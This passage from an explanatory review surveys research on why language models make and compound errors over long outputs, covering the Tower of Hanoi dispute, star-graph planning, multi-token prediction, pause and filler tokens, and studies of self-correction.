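In 2011, Ross, Geoffrey Gordon and Bagnell set out two conditions under which the growth is only linear. First, an expert who took over after any single mistake could limit the damage to a fixed number of steps, u. Second, ε measures the learner's mistakes in the situations its own actions lead to, so its training has to include those situations. The bound is then uTε. Growth is also linear in the two-state chain. An excursion off the track lasts 10 tokens on average, so a text of 1,000 tokens spends about 90 of them off track, and a text of 2,000 tokens spends about 180.

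Under teacher forcing, a language model is like a learner that only watches the expert, because every prefix it learns from is real text. How well it recovers from its own mistakes may depend on what that text contains. Ordinary writing often contains typing errors followed by normal prose, so a model can learn to carry on after one, but published proofs rarely include a wrong step followed by its correction. In reinforcement learning, the model instead learns from text it has written itself, including its mistakes.

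### Carrying out a known plan

Sinha and colleagues tested the assumptions with a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that maps five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "chair" is 14 and "stone" is −30, the total after both is −16. The team scored each update separately, so a model that added correctly to a wrong total still got credit for that turn.

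Nearly all the models that answered without a chain of thought were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. A constant error rate would have to be at least 4.5% per turn to produce this, which does not fit a nearly perfect first turn. Measured accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on.

To find out why, the team rewrote the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers were wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as that share rose, so the errors were not independent. Models made more mistakes when their history contained mistakes, and larger models showed the same effect. But when the history was entirely correct, models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100, so the length of the text did little harm on its own.

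By contrast, the accuracy of the Qwen3 reasoning models with thinking switched on stayed the same at turn 100 even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this is because reinforcement learning may weaken the tendency to continue a text in the way it has gone so far, and because these models drop their old chains of thought and start each turn's reasoning afresh. Deleting the history also helped the models without thinking, but prompting them to check their own answers helped only partly.

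The team also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. Without a chain of thought, even the largest models could add no more than about six. With one, Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432, and GPT-5 could add 2,176. If GPT-5 made errors independently, at a constant rate, and never corrected them, that rate would have to be about one in 10,000 additions. At an error rate of 0.1% per token, even with only one token per addition, it would have succeeded about 11% of the time.

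This is strong evidence against the higher values of e, but it does not show whether GPT-5 made fewer mistakes or corrected them, because the test checked only the final total. Addition is also a relatively easy test, since a model can add the numbers in groups and in any order.

Newer models still struggle with long sequences on harder tasks. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code that builds 3D scenes in which one event must trigger the next. On one set of tasks, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 (run inside the coding agent Claude Code) scored about a fifth as high on 13-stage sequences as on short ones. GPT-6 Astra's score declined much less when it ran inside OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. The network was the same in both cases, so the rate of decline depends on the system around the model as well as on how the model generates text.

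### Errors that fall on the same step

A model may also fail at long tasks because a few steps are too hard for it. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) measured this on two puzzles in *LEAD*. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution with n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. In Checkers Jumping, two blocks of n pieces swap places along a line by sliding and jumping, which takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves.

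The prompt included the optimal strategy for each puzzle, so the models only had to carry it out. Each move was a separate request that contained the current position but no history. This prevented earlier mistakes from influencing the model, but also removed any chance of noticing them.

In the Tower of Hanoi, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every step with up to 12 disks. In Checkers Jumping, it made almost no errors on most steps but failed more than half the time on a few once n reached 12. GPT-5.2 showed the same pattern at n = 15. The hard steps mostly differed between models, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone. Repeating one of these steps and taking the majority answer does not help, because most of the answers are wrong.

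Pushkin and Abbé then had the models write eight moves ahead whenever their answers to a single step disagreed. A wrong move often leads to an impossible position a few moves later, which gives the model grounds to revise its answer. On the 195-move puzzle with n = 13, this raised o4-mini's success rate from 0% to 76%. When GPT-5.2 got the first move right, it also stayed accurate through all eight, so correct steps can make later ones more reliable, in addition to errors making them less reliable.

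These results contradict the assumptions that errors are independent and occur at a constant rate, but they do not imply that long tasks are easy. One step with a 60% error rate reduces the chance of an error-free run as much as 91 steps with a 1% error rate. If errors were spread evenly, only a more accurate model or a shorter answer would help, whereas a little more context may be enough to get a hard step right.

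### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known experiment on long reasoning is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025). It tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made longer without changing the rules: the Tower of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, a river-crossing puzzle and a block-stacking puzzle. A program checked every move. The models, which included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, and Claude and DeepSeek could use up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

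Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain puzzle size, which differed by model and puzzle. In the Tower of Hanoi, the drop began at seven or eight disks, or roughly 100 to 200 moves. Near that point, the models also wrote shorter chains of thought, although they had plenty of tokens left. Putting the solution algorithm in the prompt did not help.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus, made three objections:

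- At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit leaves room for 12 disks, which need about 41,000 tokens, but not for 13, which need about 82,000. Some models also wrote that they were stopping to keep the answer short.
- The river-crossing puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, yet the test counted these cases as failures.
- When Lawsen asked for a program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, several models nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens.

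Shojaee and colleagues accepted the point about the river crossing and dropped those cases, noting that the models already failed with three pairs, a solvable puzzle of 11 moves. They also removed the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. But they rejected the output limit as a general explanation, because the first wrong move usually came early, at around move 40 of 255 with eight disks. Stopping early can explain an incomplete list of moves, but not an illegal move near its beginning. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) supports their view, since its Hanoi tests never reached their limit of 30,000 tokens.

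The programs the models wrote for Lawsen show that they knew the algorithm, although the trials were few. They don't show that the models could carry it out by hand, because a computer would make the moves. Despite their titles, the two papers therefore agree that the models could describe the solution but could not reliably write out hundreds of moves.

The positions of the first errors also conflict with a constant error rate. If every move had the same chance of being wrong, the first error would come at about the same point regardless of the number of disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with 10 disks but failed before move 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete solution for 10, so the model failed earlier on the same moves. Something about the larger puzzle, not the number of moves already made, raised the error rate.

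Random sampling was not the main cause either. When Shojaee and colleagues set DeepSeek-R1's temperature to zero, so that it always took the most probable token, it solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, compared with 18.2% under ordinary sampling.

A model may not detect its own errors. *BeyondBench* (2025) gives the example of Qwen3-4B, a small model, on a seven-disk puzzle that takes 127 moves. Without a chain of thought, the model made 22 correct moves, put disk 5 on top of disk 3, wrote 40 more moves and then, at move 63, output that it had finished.

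### Where agents first go wrong

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, measured recovery directly. Their agents answered questions by moving through a knowledge graph, a network of facts in which each link is a relation. To find the country where a film's director was born, for example, an agent would go from the film to the director, the birthplace and then the country. Every graph contained a path to the correct answer, so a failure meant the agent had chosen badly. The diagnostic tests used Llama 3.1 8B by default and changed only the method of choosing the next link.

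| Method | Average step of first error | Reached the answer after an error |
|---|---|---|
| Take the link with the best immediate score | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Keep the eight best partial paths | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Simulate 16 paths, up to three links ahead, before each move | 3.2 | 29.7% |

At the first step, the agent that looked only at immediate scores chose a high-scoring link with poor prospects 55.6% of the time. The methods performed equally well when the team forced a correct first move, and all of them failed when it forced a bad one.

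The assumption that errors are permanent is therefore nearly true for the simplest agent, but much less true for the agent that simulates what comes next, although both use the same autoregressive network. The paths were also short, often between one and four links, so an agent that went wrong at the second step had few steps left in which to recover.

Wang and colleagues go further and treat ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning as equivalent to choosing the step with the best immediate score. They prove that such a policy can be arbitrarily bad, with a case where the reward lies behind the link with the lower score. The proof holds for scores that ignore later steps. But a model that writes out several options and compares them before choosing does not follow such a policy, and its scores for the next step may already reflect where that step leads.

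### Claims of an intrinsic limit

Two papers from 2026 argue that long autoregressive reasoning must fail for mathematical reasons, whatever the model. The theorem in Liao (2026), *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, bounds the difference between the probabilities of the right and the wrong conclusion, given the model's internal state. The bound shrinks exponentially with the number of steps, so beyond some critical length the model can no longer tell the two conclusions apart.

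The proof assumes that each step multiplies the distinguishability of right and wrong runs by a factor of at most η, which is less than 1. After L steps, at most a fraction η^L of the original distinguishability is left, so the exponential decay follows directly from the assumption. Liao acknowledges that the assumption is an idealisation and does not derive it from how the networks work. The theorem also excludes backtracking, resets and outside information.

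If the state is the whole text so far, the assumption is false. Tokens never change once written, so two texts that differ at the fifth token still differ there a thousand tokens later and are no harder to tell apart. The assumption could still hold for the network's internal summary of the text if the network used early tokens less and less. But the largest models that Sinha and colleagues tested were almost perfect at turn 100 when their history was correct, so any such decay over that length was probably small.

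Liao also ran Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o in a text adventure game, where agents with periodic resets and a rule against repeating moves explored more rooms than agents without them. Liao stored the model's answer for each combination of room and available actions and reused it when the same combination came up. An agent that returned to a room could therefore get the same move again, so the design encouraged the loops that the resets removed.

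Majumdar (2026) makes two separate claims in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*. The first is that a model cannot supply information that its prompt lacks, such as a user's unstated taste in poetry. This limit applies to every kind of model, including diffusion models, but it does not rule out perfect reliability on a proof or a fully specified program.

The second claim is that autoregressive writing lowers the limit further. Majumdar states that if the error rate at each token is at most ε, an answer of L tokens fails with probability at least 1 − e^(−εL). This cannot be right as printed, because a perfect model, with an error rate of zero, meets the condition, yet the formula gives it a positive probability of failure. The bound instead requires an error rate of at least ε at every token, which makes it LeCun's argument with the same assumption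 about a persistent error rate. Majumdar also counts a text as having drifted only when the model has committed to a meaning from which it cannot get back to the target. That makes errors permanent by definition, so applying the bound to a real model would require measuring how often it makes mistakes it cannot repair.

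## Controlled experiments on planning, pausing and retrying

The argument that errors accumulate assumes a model that predicts each next token well, but training may not produce one. To find out when it does, researchers train a network on small tasks in which they control every example, and change one part of the training at a time.

### The star graph

Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle based on a star graph, which has a root with n spokes, each a chain of nodes. The prompt lists all the links in random order and names the root and the last node of one spoke. The model has to write the path between them, which is easy to find starting from the last node and hard to find starting from the root.

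Suppose the root is 4 and the spokes are 4→7→2→9 and 4→1→8→5. The prompt might list 2→9, 4→1, 8→5, 4→7, 1→8 and 7→2, and ask for the path from 4 to 9. Working backward from 9 involves no choices, because only 2 leads to 9 and only 7 leads to 2. Working forward from 4 requires choosing between 7 and 1, and the right choice depends on which spoke ends at 9.

Bachmann and Nagarajan trained several networks, including small transformers, the pretrained GPT-2 Large and Mamba (which does not use attention), on 200,000 such graphs at a time. The networks fitted the training graphs perfectly, but on new graphs of the same size their accuracy was about 1/n, the rate for picking one of the n spokes at random (50% with two spokes and 10% with ten).

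The cause is teacher forcing. When the network learns to predict 2, its input already contains the correct 7, so it only has to look up the link that starts at 7. It can predict 9 after 2 the same way. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this shortcut the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's movements. A network that has learned the shortcut gets every token after the first choice right without planning.

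That leaves a single token, the 7, to learn planning from. To predict it, the network has to chain several backward lookups, and a chain with one wrong lookup does no better than chance. Training therefore does not reward a partly correct method. If the network could perform any of ten operations at each step, a four-step path would allow 10,000 combinations, only one of which works. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under assumptions of this kind, the search time grows exponentially with the length of the path.

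They confirmed that trained networks used the shortcut by giving them a random first node in place of the correct one. Except on graphs with many spokes, the networks almost always followed that node's spoke to its end, whether or not it led to the goal.

This error occurs at the first step, so it does not depend on the length of the answer. A program that checks the path could try every spoke in turn, but then the program would be doing the planning. The number of paths to try would also multiply if the graph branched at every node.

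### Reversing the order and predicting further ahead

When Bachmann and Nagarajan trained the networks to write the path backwards (9, 2, 7, 4), with the same graphs and next-token objective, even small ones trained from scratch solved the task. In reverse order, each node can be found from the one before it with a single lookup.

Another experiment kept the order but removed the shortcut. In this "teacherless" training, a repeated dummy token replaces the correct path in the input, so the network has to predict every node from the graph alone. Most networks could not fit even the training graphs, but on some of the easier graphs, networks learned a method that worked on new graphs. These networks became accurate first on the nodes nearest the goal.

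Multi-token prediction is a milder change. The network keeps the correct prefix but has k outputs at each position, which predict the next k tokens at once. The quantity that training reduces is

$$\text{loss} = -\frac{1}{kT}\sum_{m=1}^{k}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_m(x_{t+m}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)$$

where $p_m$ is the probability from output m. With k = 1 this is ordinary next-token training. In the example, the second output at the root must predict 2, and it can't look up the link from 7 because 7 is not yet in the input.

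Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, tested this on star graphs with two spokes. With ordinary training, accuracy stayed at 50% regardless of the number of examples. With multi-token prediction at k = 2, it reached 100% after training on half a million examples. All the networks generated their answers one token at a time from the first output, so only the training differed.

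To explain the gain, Huang and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer transformer on spokes with one node between the root and the goal. The second output must predict the goal, which is in the prompt, so the first layer learns to attend to it. The second layer then learns to find the node that links to the goal, which is the node the first output must predict. In ordinary training, the signals for the two layers are mixed, and the network does not learn this method. An eight-layer transformer trained on larger star graphs showed the same backward pattern of attention.

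Removing the shortcut is only part of the benefit of multi-token training. Huang and colleagues also used a tree that branches at every node, so that looking up the last node is never enough to determine the next one. Ordinary training learned this task as the data grew, but multi-token training did better in most settings, especially with little data or a small network.

The gain varied with the task. On formula puzzles like those described earlier, with three variables in each bracket, predicting seven tokens ahead raised accuracy from 10.4% to 87.5%. On Countdown, where the player combines given numbers to reach a target, accuracy rose only from 60.3% to 64.9%.

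### Why the star graph is hard to learn

*Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration* (Frydenlund, 2025) showed that a network can learn to plan even when training doesn't block the shortcut, contrary to what the Clever Hans explanation suggests. In one experiment, the query named a random node on the spoke as the goal, rather than always the last. The shortcut still worked for every token after the first, yet small transformers learned the task on small graphs. Training on spokes of different lengths also worked.

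Frydenlund's explanation is that the original task includes no easier versions to learn from. Finding a path of five nodes requires the same backward lookups as finding a path of three, plus two more. A network trained on both lengths can learn the short path first and then extend the method, whereas training only on full spokes requires it to learn the whole method at once. Multi-token prediction also creates easier versions, because at each position the network has to predict nodes several links ahead.

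Another experiment separated choosing a spoke from following it. Before answering, the networks had to write a list pairing the first node of each spoke with its last. They learned to pick out and sort the first nodes, but usually failed to find the last ones, although this requires no choice. Only 4 of 80 training runs succeeded. The difficult part was following a chain of links without writing it down, which may not count as planning.

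The results also depended on the set-up. Random goals worked in only 3 of 20 runs with Bachmann and Nagarajan's original settings, which included a fixed set of training graphs, whereas Frydenlund generated new graphs throughout training. The remedies show that a model can learn the task through next-token training, but not that it does so reliably, because all of them stopped working as the spokes grew longer or more numerous.

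### How many steps a model can look ahead

Larger models can follow a spoke without writing out the steps, but not very far. In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) asked models only for the first node on the correct spoke and trained each model on spokes of a single length. They used a lenient test, counting a length as solved if a model did detectably better than chance with at least one number of spokes.

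| Model | Longest spoke solved, in nodes after the root |
|---|---|
| Small transformer trained from scratch | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o, with further training on the task | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with worked examples in the prompt and reasoning switched off | 7 |

The small transformer succeeded on spokes of length three, which contradicts Bachmann and Nagarajan's claim that next-token training fails completely. They based that claim on longer spokes. Scale helped much more with the number of spokes than with their length. The large models easily handled ten spokes, which the small transformer could not handle at all.

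Models trained on spokes of five nodes could also solve some problems with spokes of up to eight, but models trained directly on six, seven or eight never rose above chance. The models could therefore carry out longer plans than they could discover in training. Xu and colleagues note that small transformers in earlier work by Abulhair Saparov's team planned at least 15 steps ahead after training on a mixture of easy and hard graphs, a result that fits Frydenlund's explanation.

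Writing a chain of thought removed the limit within the range tested. Xu and colleagues taught models to write the path backwards before answering, and the models solved spokes of 20 nodes, the longest in the experiment, after only 20 training updates. The answer still ran from the root to the goal, but the models now made the hard choice after writing the text that determined it.

### Choices that come before the first word

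Some tasks have no single correct answer but still require a decision before the first token. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the joke "What kind of shoes do spies wear? Sneakers." The writer has to think of the punchline before writing the question, because "sneakers" connects shoes and spies.

They turned this into a task about a family tree that the model learns from examples. The model has to write two siblings and then their parent, in valid combinations that are not in its training data. The easy method is to choose a parent and then two of its children. With 100 parents of 20 children each, this requires learning 2,000 links. In ordinary training, the two siblings are already in the input when the model learns to predict the parent, so it can identify the parent from them and never learns to choose the parent first. It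 then has to learn directly which children are siblings, about 40,000 pairs in all.

Each model's score was the share of its outputs that were valid, distinct and new. Adding teacherless training to the ordinary objective raised the score of Gemma, a two-billion-parameter model, nearly fivefold on this task and on another about finding triangles in a network. Models with ordinary training failed mostly by repeating their training data. Reversing the order cannot help with triangles, because no corner naturally comes before the others. A small diffusion model also did better than a next-token model of similar size.

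A second remedy, called seed-conditioning, kept the next-token objective. The team put a string of random characters before each training example and a new one before each test. The models then produced varied outputs even when they always took the most probable token. With no string, or with a row of identical pause tokens in its place, Gemma produced almost nothing new, even with random sampling. Nagarajan and colleagues conjecture that a random string lets the model fix one idea at the start, whereas ordinary sampling requires it to account for all possible ideas at every token.

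The gap is in efficiency, and they expect it to shrink with more training data. In a more realistic test on news summaries, multi-token training made the outputs of larger GPT-2 models only slightly more varied at the same quality, and on one of the two datasets the difference was not always visible.

### Pausing without writing

Pause tokens can also give a model more computation before it answers. The network runs one more forward pass for each pause token, and the program ignores the network's predictions until the last pause token. This tests LeCun's complaint that a model cannot pause.

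Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, trained a one-billion-parameter model on web text in which a tenth of the tokens were pauses at random positions. They then trained it further on nine tasks, with 10 or 50 pauses between each question and its answer. This model beat a standard model on eight of the tasks. The largest gain was 18%, on a task that required finding answers in a passage, while accuracy on school mathematics problems rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%.

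The gains depended on using pauses in both stages of training. When Goyal and colleagues used them only in the second stage, the improvements were fewer and smaller, and accuracy on the mathematics problems fell. Adding periods to the input of a standard model had no effect. On the mathematics problems, 10 pauses worked best and 50 removed the gain.

Pause tokens add parallel computation but do not allow longer chains of dependent steps. In a 60-layer network, 100 pause tokens give the last position 100 more positions to collect results from, but each chain is still limited to 60 layers. If the model instead generates 100 tokens of its own, each pass can build on the token from the previous pass, so a chain can run through up to 6,000 layers.

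London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, studied transformers with a fixed number of layers whose width grows only logarithmically with input length. They proved that if these networks store numbers with a fixed number of bits, they can compute only some of the functions in AC⁰ without pause tokens, but all of them with polynomially many. With logarithmic precision, pause tokens let them compute every function in TC⁰.

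A fixed-depth transformer with polynomially many pause tokens can still compute only functions in TC⁰, so if TC⁰ and NC¹ differ, it cannot track the rearranged cups through lists of every length. Parity is in TC⁰, and London and Kanade found that two-layer transformers learned it with pause tokens and apparently could not without them. This does not conflict with the earlier proof that dots are of little use for parity, because that proof assumed that each attention head attends to a single position.

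### Filler tokens in large models

Early tests suggested that ordinary models could not use meaningless tokens unless they had trained with them. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) showed that small transformers could learn to use rows of dots for computation, but only if they also trained on written solutions whose steps could run in parallel. Later models gained the ability without such training.

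Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, tested two large open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, on short questions that they had to answer without written reasoning. They placed filler such as dots, or the numbers 1, 2, 3 and so on, between the question and the answer. On questions like "What is the age at which Mozart died plus 93?", the accuracy of DeepSeek V3 rose from 54% to about 72%. Three other tasks gave these results:

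| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
|---|---|---|
| Add two recalled facts, such as atomic numbers | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Give a letter of a name that the model must first recall | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a short chain of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

Filler made of dots, numbers or the alphabet worked about equally well, but numbers or letters in scrambled order helped less. Filler before the question did not help, which suggests that the models use the extra positions to process the question again. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, also did better when it produced the filler itself, so a model can pause on request.

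To check that the filler positions carried real results, the team copied the network's stored values at those positions from one question into the processing of another. On the Mozart type of question, this raised the first question's answer from about 96th to 11th in the model's ranking of possible next tokens, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

In the equation task, the intermediate values appeared at the filler positions in the same order of layers as in a single pass without filler, whereas in written reasoning each value appeared just before the position where the model wrote it. When DeepSeek V3 failed to add two facts, it had usually retrieved both but never computed their sum. This fits the theory that filler gives a network more room to compute but the same number of dependent steps.

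The benefit varies between models. Qwen 3 480B gained a little on the letter task and nothing on addition. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) tested smaller models on multiple-choice questions and found that the best kind and number of filler tokens differed between models. Using more than 64 padding tokens, which normally fill unused space in a batch of texts, severely reduced the accuracy of every model but one.

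Filler also hides the intermediate steps from a reader. Brauer and colleagues recovered the intermediate values in 82–94% of cases by decoding the network's activations, but their tasks had a few clear intermediate results to look for.

### Training on corrected mistakes

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, tested whether a model reasons better when its training text includes mistakes followed by corrections, which published writing usually lacks. A program generated school-style word problems in which some quantities depend on others. For example, the number of backpacks in a school may depend on the number of studios. All arithmetic used small numbers, so the main difficulty was computing the quantities in a workable order. The usual mistake was starting to compute a quantity before the ones it depended on were known.

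The team first tried to catch these mistakes from outside the model. A slightly modified copy of the network could judge with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, even though the network had been trained only on correct solutions. When the copy flagged a mistake, a program deleted the sentence and the model sampled a new one, up to ten times per problem. On problems of 23 operations, longer than any in training, this raised accuracy only from 78% to 80%. One reason is that the copy detected the model's actual mistakes only about 60% of the time. A perfect detector raised accuracy much further.

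They then put mistakes into the training text. At the start of each sentence, the program inserted a wrong quantity with a fixed probability, followed by a marker that meant "go back", and then the correct step. When that probability was one half, the text contained about one abandoned start for every correct sentence. Accuracy on the 23-operation problems rose from 78% to 94%. Both models trained on the same number of tokens, so the one that saw mistakes saw fewer problems.

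Training on mistakes did not lead the model to make many of its own. Suppose a sentence has two correct starts and eight wrong ones. If half of the training sentences begin with an error, each correct start still has a probability of 25%, and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favours probable tokens usually starts correctly. Models trained with an error probability of 20% went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average and wrote no more unnecessary steps than before.

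These models never overwrote anything. The abandoned start stayed in the text, and the marker was a signal to disregard it, much as a later entry replaces an earlier one in the simulated Turing machine.

As with pauses, timing mattered. After a model had been trained only on correct solutions, further training that adjusted a small part of the network did not teach it to correct errors, even with plenty of examples. Full retraining did, but it took as many tokens as the original training. Ye and colleagues conclude that detecting an error and finding a better step are different skills. They also made artificial mistakes by copying a step from later in a correct solution and inserting it too early as the abandoned start. These worked nearly as well as real mistakes and can be made without understanding the problem.

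A model can also learn to abandon a failed attempt. In *Learning When to Abort in Transformer Planning*, Feng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained models to write an abort marker after a move between two unlinked nodes. An outside program then discarded the attempt and restarted from the prompt, which improved results on graphs, Countdown and mazes. This method detects only illegal moves. On a star graph, a wrong spoke consists entirely of real links, so the model would have nothing to detect until the spoke ended.

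### From small networks to large ones

These experiments show that the training objective and data can prevent a network from learning a method it has the capacity to carry out. The reversed star graph is the clearest case. But the conclusions depend heavily on the task, and Frydenlund warns against using graph search as a stand-in for other kinds of search. The nodes in these graphs are random labels, whereas a real proof or program usually contains hints about which direction is promising.

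Bachmann and Nagarajan expected the same failure in longer writing. They suggested that a model trained on novels can learn to predict the resolution from the conflict and backstory before it, and so never learns to plan the backstory in advance. They did not test this. A model that drafts an outline first would avoid the problem in the same way that a backward chain of thought solves the star graph.

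Limits found in small models can also disappear in larger ones. Adding periods did not help the standard billion-parameter model tested by Goyal and colleagues, but adding dots nearly doubled DeepSeek V3's accuracy on equations. Ye and colleagues' finding that light retraining cannot teach correction may also be specific to their setting, because they used small models and did not test reinforcement learning.

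DeepSeek V3 already uses a version of multi-token prediction in training. That version links its outputs in sequence, while Huang and colleagues analysed independent outputs, so their proof does not directly cover it. The model still needed extra steps, since it failed on more than two thirds of the short chains of equations when it had no filler or written reasoning.

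## Tests of trained models: early commitment, self-correction and loops

Researchers have tested what trained models do after a wrong token by making them answer before they reason and by planting errors in their chains of thought.

### Answers that come before the reasoning

In early 2023, chatbots usually answered a yes-or-no question with "yes" or "no" and then explained why. Zhang, Press and colleagues asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 three sets of 500 such questions for *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). One set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 is prime, another whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and the third whether a list of twelve flights connected two cities. The first token was "yes" or "no" in more than 95% of replies.

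ChatGPT answered about 40% of the questions correctly and GPT-4 about 17%. The models supported their wrong answers with false claims. GPT-4, for example, wrote that 9677 is not prime because it equals 13 × 745, which is 9685. When asked separately, it correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In such checks, ChatGPT identified 67% of its own false claims and GPT-4 identified 87%. Zhang and colleagues named this pattern hallucination snowballing.

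The low scores partly reflect the test's design. Every number was prime, and the correct answer to every senator and flight question was no, so a model that leaned towards the opposite answer would get nearly all of them wrong. The separate checks are stronger evidence because they show that the model often had the information its explanation contradicted.

Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 did not help. Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question did, because the models then reasoned before they answered. Their error rates were 0% on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. About 95% of the remaining failures included a false claim that the model could identify as false when asked about it separately.

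Newer models often reason first even when the prompt tells them not to. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, asked 29 open models to give only the final answer. On two sets of mathematics problems, 43% of replies ran past 16 tokens, and about two thirds of these long replies contained a reasoning step. Long replies were more common on harder questions, which partly answers LeCun's complaint that models use the same amount of computation on easy and hard questions.

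To ensure that the model answered first, the team wrote the opening of the answer into its reply and stopped it after 16 more tokens. On competition problems where a model had ignored the instruction and replied at length, its replies were correct 38.0% of the time. On the same questions, forced answers were correct 17.7% of the time, and answers after a full chain of thought were correct 46.9% of the time.

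The team ran Qwen4-Max, a commercial model, with its reasoning mode off. A chain of thought raised its accuracy by 16.0 points over forced answers, but by only 2.7 points over the answers it gave when asked to answer directly. The second gap is smaller because the model replied at length to 79% of the questions even when asked for a direct answer.

### Reasoning that misses the point

Writing the reasoning first helps only if the reasoning reaches the fact that decides the question. In *Committed Before Reasoning*, Jo (2026) asked Qwen3-8B whether a user who wants to wash a car should walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The deciding fact is that the car has to be at the car wash, so the user should drive. In 210 runs, the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times.

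Switching thinking mode on made little difference. Depending on the prompt, the model still gave the wrong recommendation in 85–100% of samples, although nine of the ten correct answers came from runs with thinking on. One chain included the possibility that the car might already be near the car wash, but the model never determined where the car was. The apparent benefit of thinking in Jo's first experiment arose only because a 1,024-token limit cut off many chains before they reached an answer. The study covers one small model and one question, so it shows that this failure can occur despite a chain of thought but does not measure how common it is.

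*Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026) reports that a prompt asking for structured reasoning stopped helping when the model had to state its conclusion first.

Some answers hardly depend on the written steps. In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), replacing the chain of thought with an ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of 20 combinations of model and task. Replacing it with an incorrect chain changed answers more often, including more than half of every model's answers on a task about spotting anachronisms. A model that can answer without a chain can therefore still follow a wrong one.

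### Reviewing an answer without outside help

A user can also ask a model to look over its answer and try again. Early studies of this method reported large gains, but *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) traced them to a program that compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the process as soon as the model was right. Huang's team removed the key, so the model had to decide for itself whether to keep its answer.

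| Model and test | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | With the answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common-sense questions | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common-sense questions | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |

The answer key helps because it prevents the model from changing a correct answer. It can also make guessing look like self-correction. Each common-sense question has five options. A model that started at 75.8% accuracy and picked an untried option at random whenever its answer didn't match the key would reach about 88% after two more tries, compared with the 89.7% that GPT-3.5 reached.

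Without the key, a review can do harm as well as good. Let A be the accuracy of the first answers, h the share of correct answers that the review spoils, and r the share of wrong answers that it repairs. The accuracy after the review is

$$A' = A(1-h) + (1-A)\,r$$

A review raises a model's accuracy above its initial value, A, only if r/h is greater than A/(1 − A), where r is the share of wrong answers the review corrects and h is the share of correct answers it makes wrong. The more accurate the model is initially, the higher this ratio has to be. It has to be more than 1 for a model that starts at 50%, and more than 21 for GPT-4, which started at 95.5%.

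The GPT-4 results come from samples of 200 questions, so the drop from 95.5% to 89.0% amounts to 13 questions. However, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 2 also scored lower after reviewing their answers than before, with all three review prompts tested.

Models that solve problems well can still have difficulty judging solutions. Kuang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Atomic to Agentic*, gave newer models worked solutions to mathematics problems, and some of the solutions contained errors. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro correctly judged whether a solution was right or wrong in 46%, 49% and 53% of cases, although GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro solve every problem in a standard test set. The models found the first wrong step in 36–51% of cases. They were not judging their own solutions. GPT-4o, an older model, marked where the errors were, so some of the low scores may come from labelling mistakes.

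### How models learned to write "wait"

Reasoning models review their work without being asked. In their chains of thought, they write words like "wait" and "alternatively", then check their work or try a new approach. Zhang and colleagues suggested in 2023 that training on wrong solutions followed by corrections might teach this, but reinforcement learning can produce it without such examples.

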